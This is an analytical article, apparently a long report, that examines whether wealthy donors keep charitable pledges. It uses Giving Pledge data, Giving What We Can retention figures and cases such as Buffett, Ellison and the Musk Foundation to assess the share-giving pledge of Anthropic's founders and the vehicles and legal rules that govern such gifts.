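| Signatory | Given | Wealth in 2010 | Gifts as a share of 2010 wealth | Share given by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren Buffett | $55 billion | $47 billion | 117% | 25% |
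| Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates | $58 billion | $53 billion | 109% | 30% |
| Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan | $9.8 billion | $4 billion | 245% | 5% |
| Larry Ellison (Oracle) | $1 billion | $28 billion | 4% | 0.6% |

Buffett and the Gateses made some of these gifts before 2010, so the fourth column overstates their progress. Zuckerberg and Chan have kept the pledge more than twice over if it applies to their wealth when they signed, but have barely started if it applies to their wealth now. The second reading fits the pledge better, because signatories promise most of their wealth and may give it at death, out of whatever they have then. Ellison is far behind on either reading.

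### How people can give every year and still get richer

Suppose a signatory has $10 billion. Each year the fortune grows by 9%, and then they give away 5% of it. The fortune still grows by about 3.6% a year (1.09 × 0.95 = 1.0355), reaching $16.9 billion after 15 years. The gifts add up to $10.6 billion, but that is only 38% of the $27.4 billion in gifts and remaining wealth combined, so the signatory hasn't kept the pledge to give away most of their wealth.

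The result depends heavily on how fast they give. This table assumes the same starting fortune and growth:

| Given each year | Fortune after 15 years | Share given after 15 years | Time to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | $30.4 billion | 10% | Never |
| 4% | $19.7 billion | 32% | Never |
| 5% | $16.9 billion | 38% | 31 years |
| 7% | $12.3 billion | 51% | 15 years |
| 10% | $7.5 billion | 66% | 9 years |

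The lowest rate is based on actual giving. The consultancy Bridgespan found that about 2,000 American families with at least $500 million gave away about 1.2% of their assets in 2017, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. If a donor gives 4% a year, the share given approaches 48% but never reaches half, however long the donor lives.

The 32 signatories' actual fortunes grew faster than the one in the example. IPS found that they increased by 283%, or about 9.4% a year, even after subtracting everything the signatories gave away. (IPS's figure of almost 19% a year ignores compounding.) Chuck Collins, another IPS researcher, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that this growth was "not the fault of the billionaires" and came from how the economy is organised.

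He is too lenient, because signatories choose how fast to give. MacKenzie Scott received $38 billion, largely in Amazon shares, when she divorced Jeff Bezos in 2019. By the end of 2024 she had given away almost $19 billion and had $24 billion left, a score of 44% after five years. *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts* (Lake, 2026) reports that her total giving reached $26.2 billion in 2025.

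### The Giving Pledge's reply and IPS's politics

The Giving Pledge told Lutz that IPS had painted "a misleading picture" by relying on incomplete data and leaving out gifts to foundations and other intermediaries. The complaint about foundations is wrong, because IPS counted $164 billion of gifts to foundations. Without those gifts, it could not have concluded that the Arnolds had kept their pledge.

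The complaint about incomplete data is fair, as IPS acknowledges. Outsiders can't trace most gifts through donor-advised funds, and some donors give anonymously. IPS credits Steve Case, who founded America Online, and his wife, Jean, with about $142 million since 2001. The couple told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2019 that they had given more than $300 million and had written the pledge into their estate plans. With a fortune of $2.3 billion, they would still have given only about 12%. Missing gifts on that scale would not bring most living signatories up to half, although they might matter for someone already close.

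IPS wants much higher taxes on wealth, and its report strongly criticises some donors. These views affect its conclusion that the pledge is "unfulfillable" more than they affect its figures. Anyone can download its data, and Capital Research Center's *A report on the Giving Pledge* repeats its main findings without disputing them, even though the centre is conservative and describes IPS as left of centre. IPS's choices also don't all favour its case. It counted gifts to signatories' own foundations, which made their giving look better, but it left out people who had given away so much that they were no longer billionaires, which made signatories look worse.

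Defenders can argue that these counts don't measure what the pledge's founders wanted, which was to change what rich people expect of each other. Collins himself thinks the pledge has helped donors explain their giving and learn from one another. It may have done more abroad, in countries with less of a tradition of large-scale giving. Azim Premji, who built the technology company Wipro and was the first Indian to sign, had given away $21 billion by 2019. But *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026) reports that Melinda French Gates, who helped start the pledge, said no when asked in 2025 whether her fellow signatories had given enough.

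### Do signatories give more than other billionaires?

If signing made people more generous, signatories should give more than similar billionaires who didn't sign. A few comparisons point that way. *Forbes* found that 74% of the 400 richest Americans had given away less than 5% of their fortunes and only 11 people had given 20% or more, in rankings reprinted by Graphic Online. The 17.8% average among the 2010 signatories looks much better, but IPS counts money in foundations and *Forbes* does not. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) listed the 50 biggest American donors of 2024, who included 13 of the 179 living US signatories (7%) and 19 of the 400 richest Americans (5%). The two groups overlap, and some large donors don't give every year.

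But about a quarter of signatories had known gifts of less than $1 million over the previous decade, according to figures from the data company Altrata cited by Burleigh. George Soros attended the private dinner in 2009 that led to the pledge but never signed it. Lake reports that *Forbes* estimates he has given away 76% of his fortune, compared with 30% for Buffett.

Even if signatories clearly gave more than other billionaires, that would not prove that signing was the reason. Self-made billionaires are more likely to sign than heirs, as Brookings found, and they also tend to give more. Many early signatories, such as Feeney and Ted Turner, had made enormous gifts years before the pledge existed. A fair test would compare the later giving of signatories and non-signatories of similar age, wealth and past giving. None of these comparisons does that, so the pledge's effect on giving remains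 unknown.

### What this suggests about AI founders

The record covers only 22 deaths, so it is a rough guide to what AI founders will do. Even if the dead signatories were a random sample of people who make such promises, the true rate of keeping them could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 57%. They aren't a random sample, because they all died within 15 years of signing, and most were far older when they signed than Anthropic's founders are now. The founders may have decades in which to give or change their minds.

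The Anthropic founders also set themselves a higher target, 80%. Hilton gave 77% and Pickens about 67%, so both kept the Giving Pledge but would have missed that target. At most six of the 22 could have reached it. To be 75% sure that a founder would give 80%, someone starting from 6 in 22 would need evidence about eight times as common among people who keep such a promise as among people who don't. Starting from 8 in 22, they would need evidence about five times as common.

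The founders promised a percentage of their shares, so growth in their wealth cannot put the target out of reach as it does in the example above. A founder who gave away 5% of the original shares every year would reach 80% in 16 years, whatever happened to the price. Founders who fell behind could not blame their growing wealth, as Giving Pledge signatories can.

The living signatories whose fortunes most resemble those of AI lab founders are technology founders who kept their shares as the price rose sharply, and they have mostly given little. Zuckerberg and Chan have given 5%. Musk had given about $8.4 billion when IPS counted, or 2% of his wealth, and much of that was still in his foundation or donor-advised funds. Scott's fortune also came from technology shares, but she never ran Amazon and didn't need the shares to control it. Like Zuckerberg, Anthropic's founders run their company,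 but its voting rules let them give away nearly all their shares and still help control it, so they couldn't justify keeping the shares by saying they need them to stay in charge.

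## Do givers' commitments weaken with time and wealth?

Many people's commitments weaken with time. Fewer than a third of people who pledge a tenth of their income to charity through one well-documented scheme still record gifts five years later. The effect of wealth is harder to isolate, because the very rich are few and rarely explain their decisions.

A sincere promise can fail because the giver's values change, they keep putting off the gift, they start to count other things as charity, or they lose the money. Each of these has happened to a well-known billionaire.

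### Brian Armstrong's change of mind

Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, signed the Giving Pledge in December 2018. He said that beyond a certain level of wealth "there is little additional utility from spending more on yourself", according to The Block's *Brian Armstrong joins pledge to donate his wealth to charity* (2018). Entrepreneur's *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows* reports that his letter disappeared from the pledge's website in 2024 without any public explanation.

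In 2026, when he was worth nearly $10 billion, Brian Armstrong told a podcast that a lot of charities are "actually net negative on the world". He also feared losing control of any foundation he set up (Lake (2026), in *Billionaire Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong says most charities are ‘net negative’*). He still gives through a donor-advised fund, and his views in 2026 may not be why the letter vanished two years earlier. Leaving seems to have done him little harm, and he still runs Coinbase.

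Peter Thiel told The New York Times that he had "gently encouraged" Giving Pledge signatories to "unsign it" and that most of those he had spoken to regretted signing, according to Angelo (2026), in *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*. The headline suggests his campaign is working, but the article names nobody who left because of him, and 14 people signed in 2025, up from 4 in 2024. When Thiel warned Musk against donating, Musk seemed unsure what else to do with his money. By Thiel's account, he replied, "What am I supposed to do—give it to my children?" (Coacci (2025), in *Peter Thiel says he warned Elon Musk to ditch donating*).

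Thiel could still affect AI founders without persuading any of them directly, because backing out of a pledge would hurt their reputations less if other technology billionaires came to see it as sensible.

### Warren Buffett's long postponement

Buffett has given away Berkshire Hathaway shares every year since 2006, yet at 96 he still owns more than $160 billion of them (Lake, 2026, *Warren Buffett is giving $5.4 billion to his family foundations for Thanksgiving*). Angelo reports that in 2025 he told shareholders he had once considered "various grand philanthropic plans" but that they "did not prove feasible".

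In July 2026 Buffett set a deadline, promising to dispose of all his Berkshire stock by 2034 (Randall (2026), in *Buffett accelerates $6B giving plan, drops Gates Foundation from list*). He gave about $11.4 billion in 2026. Even if the share price never rose again, he would have to increase his gifts by about 12% every year to finish by 2034, when he would be 104.

Buffett changed his choice of recipients while he still held the shares. He gave the Gates Foundation about $48 billion over two decades, but in 2024 he said it would get nothing after his death and that his three children would have to agree unanimously on where the money went (ABC News' *Warren Buffett donates again to the Gates Foundation*). In July 2026 he left the foundation out of his summer gifts for the first time since 2006, as details emerged of Bill Gates's relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. All of Buffett's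 shares are now due to go to four family foundations.

None of this breaks Buffett's promise to give away more than 99% of his wealth, and he had every right to change his mind. But a charity that had counted on money from his estate would have lost it. The Anthropic founders have not named a date or a recipient, so they have even more room than Buffett to wait and reconsider.

### Larry Ellison's new definition

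Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, promised in 2010 to give away 95% of his wealth. In July 2025 he announced in a post that he was "amending" his pledge to concentrate his resources on the Ellison Institute of Technology, which he founded (Fortune, 2025). The institute is a for-profit organisation that works on problems such as hunger, disease and climate change. Entrepreneur reports that his new plans include for-profit ventures that the pledge does not cover.

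Ellison described the change as "promising to do more", and he may be right that a company can do more than a grant can to cure a disease or grow food cheaply. But the owner can also profit from the company, and outsiders can't tell how much of the investment is a gift. If investing in useful businesses counts as philanthropy, an AI founder could fulfil a pledge by keeping shares in an AI company and arguing that its products benefit humanity.

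Larry Ellison's fortune had grown about tenfold since he signed the Giving Pledge, according to the 2025 New York Times article *Larry Ellison Wants to Do Good, Do Research and Make a Profit*. He had rarely engaged with the other signatories, although he disliked any suggestion that he was backing away from the pledge.

That December he committed $40 billion to his son's Paramount deal (Lutz, 2025, *Larry Ellison’s $40 billion pledge to his son’s Paramount deal*). Fortune (2025) had estimated his wealth at $393 billion in September, so the 5% he had once planned to keep would have been less than $20 billion. He could still donate whatever he gets from the investment. Warner Bros. Discovery, the company Paramount was trying to buy, had objected to relying on a trust that Ellison could revoke, so he gave an irrevocable personal guarantee. The charities that might have benefited from his plan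 to give away 95% of his wealth have never been able to demand such a guarantee.

### Sam Bankman-Fried's lost fortune

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, built much of his reputation on a promise to give away nearly everything he earned. His grantmaking organisation, the FTX Future Fund, opened in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million that year. It had committed about $132 million by the end of June.

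In November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, which could not repay them because it had misused the money. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Charities that had planned around the money had to find other funders, and some that had already received grants faced claims for repayment. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

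Fraud makes his case unusual, but honest founders can also lose fortunes held in a single company. If Anthropic's share price fell by 90%, the founders could still fully keep their promise, since they pledged shares, but charities would receive about $11 billion instead of $112 billion. Charities are safer if founders give early, because the charities can then sell the shares and spread the risk.

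### People who gave quickly

MacKenzie Scott signed the Giving Pledge in May 2019 and announced her first $1.7 billion of gifts 14 months later. In 2025 she gave $7.2 billion to more than 120 organisations, according to Angelo, equal to about 30% of the fortune she had left at the end of 2024. She has a small team and attaches few conditions to her gifts, so she didn't need to build a large foundation first.

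Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna took longer to give large sums. They signed the Giving Pledge in 2010, when they were in their twenties. Tuna soon left her job as a journalist to work on their giving full time, and they worked with GiveWell to learn how to choose charities. They have since given more than $4 billion, mostly through the organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

Moskovitz was busy running a software company, Asana, so it helped that Tuna had made philanthropy her job. Anthropic's founders, who work in a competitive industry, could hire people to do this work, but until they do, lack of time may delay their gifts as much as lack of will.

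### How long ordinary givers keep going

The best data on whether givers keep their commitments come from Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities until they retire. About 9,700 people took this pledge between 2009 and 2024. Recording gifts on its website is optional.

Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, pooled the records of people who joined from 2013 to 2023 and fitted a curve:

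share recording a gift after *t* years = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^*t*

The share starts at 59% in the first year, falls to 44% a year later and reaches 29% after five years. The curve levels off at 27.8%, the share assumed never to stop giving.

Data published by Giving What We Can for each year's joiners make the floor look optimistic:

| Year joined | Members | First year | 3 years later | 5 years later | Latest figure |
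|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 97 | 48% | 57% | 40% | 37% (after 11 years) |
| 2014 | 394 | 57% | 33% | 30% | 26% (after 9 years) |
| 2016 | 960 | 48% | 33% | 30% | 27% (after 7 years) |
| 2018 | 605 | 58% | 31% | 23% | 23% (after 5 years) |
| 2020 | 1,018 | 71% | 37% | n/a | 37% (after 3 years) |

Members who joined in 2018 had already fallen below the supposed floor after five years. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* also found that members drop out faster than the organisation had estimated.

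Some members give without recording it. To estimate how many, Whitfield surveyed members who had recorded nothing for 2023, and 28 of the 48 who replied said they had given to highly effective charities. But people who had kept their promise were probably more likely to reply, so Whitfield followed up with 50 of those who hadn't. All six who gave a figure said they had given nothing to such charities.

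From these answers he estimated that only about 40% of members gave to highly effective charities in 2023. That figure is fragile, because two more people in the follow-up said they had donated but did not say how much, and counting them as givers would raise it to about 53%. Taking the first survey at face value would raise it to 73%.

Few members formally resign. Only 103 of the 10% pledges ended in 2023 and 2024, about 1% of the total, while thousands of other members recorded no donations. If AI founders behave similarly, most of their broken pledges will go unannounced.

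Smaller surveys have looked at "value drift", the tendency of people's values to change, often away from altruism. Savoie (2018), in *Empirical data on value drift*, tracked committed members of the effective altruism movement whom he knew and found that about half drifted over five years. Most of those he spoke to had been very confident that they would stay altruistic, which is a reason to give little weight to a founder's own confidence. Other samples showed lower rates, especially among people who were deeply involved. A rough pooled estimate is 23% over five years, with a plausible range of 5% to 41%.

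### What delay could cost

Most dropouts stop recording gifts early, but among members who joined from 2014 to 2016, the share recording gifts still fell by about 3% to 5% a year after the fifth year. The table shows the share of a pledge we should expect a founder to pay if the founder had the same chance each year of permanently losing the will to give.

| Schedule | 3% annual risk | 5% annual risk |
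|---|---|---|
| Everything now | 100% | 100% |
| Equal gifts over 5 years | 94% | 90% |
| Equal gifts over 20 years | 76% | 64% |
| One gift after 20 years | 54% | 36% |

If all seven founders faced this risk, giving over 20 years instead of 5 would cost charities between $20 billion and $30 billion in expected gifts at the offer price. Waiting could still be worthwhile if the gains from rising shares and more effective giving were large enough to make up for the risk that the gift never comes.

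Savoie concludes that someone who is certain to stay altruistic can save for future donations in an ordinary account, but someone who may change should use a donor-advised fund, because money in one is very hard to take back for personal use.

### Do billionaires behave like ordinary donors?

The comparison is unfair to billionaires in one important way. Many of the members who replied to Whitfield's follow-up survey said they had too little income to give in 2023 or meant to give later. A founder with $20 billion can't plausibly claim to have too little money to give. The founders are also past some of the life changes that Savoie links to drift, such as leaving university for a first job, though marriage and children can still change their plans.

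Billionaires can, however, put off giving as easily as less wealthy donors. A Giving What We Can member falls behind after missing a year, but an Anthropic founder could give nothing for ten years without falling behind. The founder would also be giving up billions, whereas the average member who recorded a gift gave about $8,500 a year.

The data exclude anyone who gave more than $1 million a year on average, because the organisation concluded that it had not influenced their giving. Even among ordinary members, those who gave more than $25,000 in 2023 credited the organisation with 43% of their donations, compared with 67% for those who gave between $5,000 and $25,000. People's guesses about what they would otherwise have given are unreliable, but the pattern suggests that large donors' giving depends more on their own convictions than on having signed a pledge. A founder's pledge may therefore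 show that they are already generous without making them more likely to keep giving.

Giving What We Can members who keep donating tend to give more as the years pass. Among those who joined in 2017, the average recorded gift rose from about $5,600 to $10,400 in six years, which fully made up for the members who had stopped. The Anthropic founders, by contrast, have nearly equal stakes and have each promised 80%, so if one stopped giving, the others would have to exceed their pledges to replace the lost $16 billion.

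### What makes resolve last

*Give More Tomorrow* (2011), by the economist Anna Breman, describes two field experiments with charities' existing monthly donors in Sweden. Fundraisers asked some donors to increase their gifts immediately and others to agree to an increase that would start later. The second group agreed to increases about 32% larger on average. They already paid by automatic transfer, so the larger gifts would start unless they cancelled them.

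Anthropic's founders made their promise under similar conditions, months before the IPO let them sell shares on a public market. Breman's result suggests the delay may have made them more generous. But her donors kept giving unless they acted to stop, whereas a founder has to act to give anything.

Founders could copy her design by telling a broker to transfer a fixed number of shares every quarter. An average founder who wanted to give away 5% of the original stake each year would transfer about 3 million shares a quarter. Neither Altman nor any of the seven has announced such a schedule.

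Gratitude may also help givers keep their pledges. In *The Pledging Puzzle* (2021), the economists James Andreoni and Marta Serra-Garcia ran an experiment in which people could pledge a gift and later back out. Thanking those who pledged made them significantly less likely to break their promise. This is some evidence against the worry that early praise lets founders enjoy the credit without giving the money, although the sums were tiny compared with a founder's.

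Small early gifts also seem to predict lasting commitment. Giving What We Can found that people who took a temporary trial pledge before promising 10% stayed much longer than other members. The trial may not have caused this, since only about a tenth of trial pledgers went on to the full pledge, and they were presumably the keenest. Early gifts can still help outsiders judge which founders are committed, even if giving doesn't make anyone more committed. The only substantial gift by an Anthropic founder on public record is Dario Amodei's gift of 4.6 million shares to donor-advised funds.

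The founders' greatest advantage in keeping their pledges is their peers. About half of their staff are donating shares, and Daniela Amodei works with committed donors on GiveWell's board. Ellison kept his distance from other signatories, while Moskovitz and Tuna worked closely with GiveWell from the start. But people who already intend to give may seek out such company.

Public reporting of the founders' gifts is only partly in place. US securities rules require a listed company's directors and senior executives to disclose gifts of its stock within two business days, so the public will see when Dario or Daniela Amodei gives away shares. Founders who are neither directors nor senior executives may not have to report theirs. None of the seven publishes a running total of gifts towards the 80%, though doing so would make a decade of delay much easier to notice.

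## Where pledged money goes: foundations, donor-advised funds and companies

A founder can keep a pledge in full before any working charity receives a dollar. US law treats a gift to the founder's own private foundation or to a donor-advised fund as complete on the day the founder makes it. The founder gets the tax relief that day, and the money can stay in the foundation or fund for decades. Nearly 80% of the original Giving Pledge signatories' gifts went to foundations.

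### Four routes for one share

Suppose an Anthropic founder in California wants to give away a share that cost almost nothing and is now worth $83, the offer price. Selling it first could mean paying about $31 in federal and state tax, leaving $52 for charity. Giving away the share itself avoids that tax.

A working charity such as GiveDirectly would get the full $83. It could sell the share the same day without paying tax and spend the money at any pace. The founder could deduct $83 from taxable income but could not take the share back. Donors can attach conditions to such gifts.

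If the share goes to a private foundation, the founder gets a deduction and usually stays in charge, because founders choose the directors and can serve as one. The foundation must pay out about 5% of its investments each year and publish a tax return listing every grant. The founder can't take the share back or, with few exceptions, do business with the foundation. Until Anthropic's IPO, a founder could deduct only what the share had cost for a gift to a foundation.

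With a donor-advised fund, the charity that runs the account usually approves the grants the founder recommends, but no law sets a deadline for paying out the money. The charity publishes its grants but not which donor recommended them, so outsiders can't tell where a founder's money went.

Moving the share into a philanthropic LLC changes much less, because the founder still owns the LLC and can take the share back at any time. The founder gets a tax deduction only when the LLC gives the share to a public charity. In exchange for giving up an immediate deduction, the founder can use the money for political campaigns, business investments or payments to individuals. Pollard and Grantham-Philips report that LLCs also have to disclose less than foundations. Anthropic chose an LLC for its Public Benefit Fund.

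| Route | Tax deduction | Required payout | Public record | Who decides | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working charity | At once, up to 30% of the year's income | None | The charity's accounts, usually without donors' names | The charity | No |
| Private foundation | At once, up to 20% of the year's income | About 5% of investments a year | Assets, directors and every grant | Directors the giver usually chooses | No |
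| Donor-advised fund | At once, up to 30% of the year's income | None | All the sponsoring charity's grants, but not whose account paid | The sponsoring charity in law, usually the giver in practice | No |
| Philanthropic LLC | Only when it gives to a charity | None | Very little | The giver | Yes |

The income limits greatly reduce the deductions available to someone giving away 80% of a fortune. Suppose an average Anthropic founder gives away $16 billion of shares and sells the other $4 billion. If those sales were the founder's only income, the founder could never deduct more than 30% of $4 billion, or $1.2 billion. The founder would benefit more from avoiding capital gains tax on the $16 billion, which could save almost $6 billion.

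### When a pledge counts as kept

A pledge usually counts as fulfilled once the pledged share has left the giver's ownership for charitable use. A gift to a foundation or donor-advised fund counts even if the foundation or fund has never made a grant. The Giving Pledge accepts both kinds of gift, and both would count in Abramovitch's bet on Dario Amodei. Shares moved into an LLC don't count, because the founder still owns them. But Anthropic says in its filing only that the founders will "dedicate" their shares to philanthropic causes, and a founder could argue that moving them into an LLC counts as dedicating them.

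The stricter *Forbes* test counts only money that has reached charities, so it is better for judging whether a pledge has helped anyone. The usual test is more useful for judging whether the founder can still back out.

### How the 5% rule works

The Musk Foundation's *Form 990-PF*, the tax return that private foundations must publish, shows the calculation for 2024:

1. The foundation's securities and cash averaged $9.05 billion over the year.
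2. It subtracted 1.5%, an allowance for cash that it needs for its work, which left $8.91 billion.
3. It took 5% of that, or $445.5 million.
4. Small adjustments brought the required payout to $446.2 million.

By the end of the year the foundation's assets had reached $14.7 billion, mostly because its Tesla shares had risen sharply. The required payout was only 3% of that. A foundation also has until the end of the following year to pay before it faces a 30% tax on whatever it still owes.

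Because the minimum payout is a percentage of whatever remains, it never empties a foundation. A foundation that started with 100 shares and gave away 5% of its holding each year would have about 49 shares after 14 years and 36 after 20. It would still get richer if its shares rose in value by more than about 5% a year.

### The Musk Foundation

In late 2021 Elon Musk gave about $5.7 billion of Tesla shares to a recipient he did not name. About a year later a tax filing showed that the recipient was his own foundation (Alexander 2022, *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year*). The foundation sent about $160 million to nonprofits in 2021, less than 3% of what Musk had given it.

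The Musk Foundation is now the fifth-largest private foundation in the United States, and its website has 33 words, according to Internazionale's *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026), a translation of an article from The Economist. The foundation's tax return shows that Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs his family office, each worked about an hour a week for it in 2024, and that the third director worked about six minutes a week.

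Most of the money has gone to another nonprofit, called The Foundation, which Musk set up to run a school in Bastrop, Texas. The 2023 figures come from Bloomberg Tax's *Musk’s Foundation Sent Most of Its Millions to His Entities* (2024), the 2024 figures from the return, and the 2025 figures from Tronco's *Fortune* article, *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week* (2026).

| Year | Assets at year end | Total given | Given to The Foundation |
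|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $9.5 billion | $237 million | $137 million (58%) |
| 2024 | $14.7 billion | $474 million | $370 million (78%) |
| 2025 | About $16 billion | Nearly $400 million | Over $310 million (about 78%) |

In 2024 another $35 million went to Fidelity Charitable, which runs donor-advised funds. That left about $69 million for all other recipients, including $1.4 million for GiveDirectly and $1.25 million for the food-bank network Feeding America. The $69 million was about 0.5% of the foundation's year-end assets, although all $474 million counted towards the 5% rule.

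The Foundation has barely begun to spend its share of the money. In the year to June 2025 it spent $767,579, sold none of its Tesla shares and ended with $779.8 million in net assets, according to Novaknown's *The World's Richest Man Gives Away Less Than You Do* (2026). Novaknown is a small blog that clearly dislikes Musk, but it takes these figures from the school's tax returns. It calculates that at that rate the money would last the school, which has room for about 50 pupils, more than 1,000 years. That calculation is unfair if Musk builds the university he has planned, since $780 million would be a modest endowment for one. The Texas Tribune (2025) found it unclear where the university would be or whether it would ever exist.

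US tax law generally doesn't let a foundation count a grant toward its required annual payout if the foundation's own insiders control the recipient, unless the recipient soon spends the money. The Musk Foundation counted all its grants to The Foundation, a school, so it evidently regards the school as legally independent. Bloomberg Tax describes the school as one of the entities Musk controls, and the return lists the same post office box for both organisations. A shared address doesn't prove control, but the case shows that money can count as given away even when the founder's associates are at both the foundation that gives it and the charity that receives it.

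### Musk's years below 5%

The Musk Foundation paid out less than the legal minimum for 2024, as it had in each of the previous three years, according to Newser's *Musk's $14B Charity Doesn't Have a Very Far Reach*. The law allows foundations to pay a year late, as the Musk Foundation has been doing. Most of the $474 million it paid out in 2024 went towards the $421.8 million it still owed for 2023. Only $52.6 million counted towards 2024, so it had to pay another $393.6 million in 2025.

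Its giving in 2025 was almost exactly that amount. If its assets averaged even $12 billion that year, it would have to give away about $590 million for 2025, nearly all of it payable in 2026. The foundation can avoid the 30% tax indefinitely this way, as long as each year it gives away what it still owes from the year before.

Some of its other grants have gone to places where Musk does business. In 2025 it gave $9.4 million for patient care and $5.9 million to an anti-poverty group in the Memphis area, where his AI company runs its Colossus data centres. Fortune (2025) cites an earlier New York Times report on a $20 million donation to schools in Cameron County, Texas, after a SpaceX ship blew up there. The patients and pupils benefit whatever his motives, but a donor with no business in either place might have found people in greater need elsewhere.

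### The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative

In December 2015, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan pledged 99% of their Facebook shares, then worth about $45 billion. Zuckerberg's fortune now exceeds $200 billion (Witman, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg’s fortune tops $200 billion*). The couple ran their philanthropy through an LLC, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, to choose their own timing, invest in for-profit companies and pay for policy advocacy. They also make some grants through a foundation and a donor-advised fund.

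The announcement did not itself transfer the couple's pledged shares. Zuckerberg still has about 13% of Meta and a majority of the votes. The $9.8 billion that IPS credits the couple with giving is about 22% of the pledged shares' 2015 value.

Their causes have changed more than their promise. The Initiative's early work included affordable housing in California, criminal justice reform and education. It also promised $3 billion for science over a decade, including $600 million to create the Biohub, a research centre where scientists and engineers would build new tools together (Biohub, *Supporting Scientific Research to Cure, Prevent, or Manage All Diseases*).

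In November 2025 Zuckerberg and Chan made the Biohub their main philanthropic project. Their *An update from our founders* said it would receive "the vast majority of our resources", because advances in AI might allow scientists to cure or prevent all diseases much sooner than expected. Axios' *Zuckerberg and Chan bet AI can cure all disease* (2025) reported that the Biohub also took over EvolutionaryScale, an AI research company. Earlier that year the Initiative had removed mentions of diversity, equity and inclusion from its website, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Zuckerberg, Chan shift bulk of philanthropy to science*.

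Moving money to a better opportunity is sensible, and curing diseases may well do more good than the couple's housing grants did. But when the couple's priorities changed, groups working on housing or criminal justice had no claim on the money. The couple did not break their pledge, because it never named a cause, and the Anthropic founders' pledge doesn't name one either.

The new focus is also close to Zuckerberg's business. In October 2026 Biohub and two US government agencies announced a $1.8 billion programme to produce open biological data for training AI models. Meta, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company, are contributing a combined $300 million, according to Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026). Anyone will be able to use the data, so Meta will be far from the only beneficiary. But an AI founder who gives to AI research may find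 it hard to separate the public's interest from the company's.

### The Gates Foundation's closing date

Bill Gates plans to give 99% of his remaining fortune, about $108 billion, to his foundation, which must spend all its money before it closes in 2045. The foundation has already paid out more than $100 billion and plans to spend more than $200 billion between 2025 and 2045, according to the Indian newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026). Gates argues that a deadline lets the foundation spend more on problems that need solving now.

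The plan requires much faster giving than the law does. A foundation whose investments earned 9% a year could spend about 11% of its starting assets every year for 20 years before the money ran out. If it paid out only the legal minimum of 5%, it would have about twice its starting assets after 20 years.

Gates also keeps control. He chairs the foundation, and outsiders could not stop its board from changing the date. He has changed it before, having once planned for the foundation to outlast its founders by decades. But a public deadline lets anyone check whether spending is on course, which nobody can do with an undated pledge. Most of the money goes to organisations that other people run. In August 2026, for example, the foundation promised $540.2 million over ten years to a health research institute at the University of Washington (Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation gives $540 million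 to UW health institute*).

### Should founders keep control and give slowly?

Musk defends his slow giving by saying it is "very difficult to give money away for the reality of goodness" (quoted by Tronco). He has a point, since a founder who has spent 20 years building a company may know little about malaria or schools, and large gifts made in a hurry can go to the wrong people. He also argues that his companies are his way of improving the world, and said in 2023 that Tesla had done more for the environment than all other companies combined (reprinted in Deccan Herald). Even if that were true, it would be a reason to keep investing in Tesla, but it would not explain why his foundation holds $16 billion or why he spends so little time on it.

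Zuckerberg and Chan have a stronger case for patience, because the Biohub's scientists work on projects that last 10 to 15 years and need a funder who won't lose interest. But a founder could give an independent institute the full cost of the work at the start, which would protect the scientists if the founder later changed plans.

The best argument for waiting is that invested money grows. If two foundations each start with $1 billion and earn 9% a year, one that spends everything in equal annual amounts over 20 years gives away about $2.2 billion. One that pays only the 5% minimum gives away about $1.5 billion in that time and still has $2.0 billion to spend. The second foundation can do more good if the problems are still there and no more expensive to solve, and if its directors eventually spend the money. But a child who dies of malaria this year gains nothing from a larger grant in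 2046, and the 5% rule never forces the directors to spend the rest.

Critics such as Chuck Collins of IPS see slow giving as a way for the rich to keep power. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that if signatories' wealth keeps growing as it has, the result will be "huge amounts of money parked in family-controlled foundations" rather than billions for working charities. Taxpayers help pay for this. Steve Latham, who founded a company that handles gifts of shares, estimated that Musk's 2021 donation could have saved him $4.58 billion in tax, about 80% of its value, according to Novaknown. That is probably too high, because Latham assumed Californian tax rates and Musk had said he had moved to Texas. But even a much smaller saving would have come years before most of the money reached anyone. Kathleen Enright, who heads the Council on Foundations, an association of grantmakers, objected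 that the Musk Foundation "is not a private, family-owned company", as quoted in Alliance magazine's *The billionaire’s philanthropy is corrosive to everything philanthropy should stand for*.

The objection applies fully to the Musk Foundation and only partly to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. Zuckerberg kept control of the shares in his LLC, but he gets no tax deduction for them until they go to a charity. By contrast, founders can never take back money they give to a foundation or donor-advised fund, which protects charities if the founders change their minds. But the founders have already received the tax relief, so they have little reason to pass the money on quickly.

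Dario Amodei has given shares to donor-advised funds. He can't reclaim them, but the public has no way to learn whether a working charity has received any of the money.

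## When a pledge can be enforced, and how founders could bind themselves

US courts enforce some charitable promises, but only when the donor made the promise to someone in particular. The Anthropic founders made theirs to the public, so nobody could win a lawsuit against a founder who broke it. The founders could bind themselves by signing contracts or by giving up shares now, as many of their employees have done.

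### When a court will enforce a promise to give

A promise to make a gift normally has no legal force in the United States. If a founder promises a friend a car and then changes her mind, the friend can't sue. Courts are more generous to charities, and a charity can argue any of the following:

- It gave something in return, such as naming a building after the donor or agreeing to raise matching money. Lawyers call this consideration, and it turns the promise into a contract.
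- It relied on the promise. If a charity hires staff because of a pledge, and the donor should have expected that, a court may enforce the pledge to prevent an injustice.
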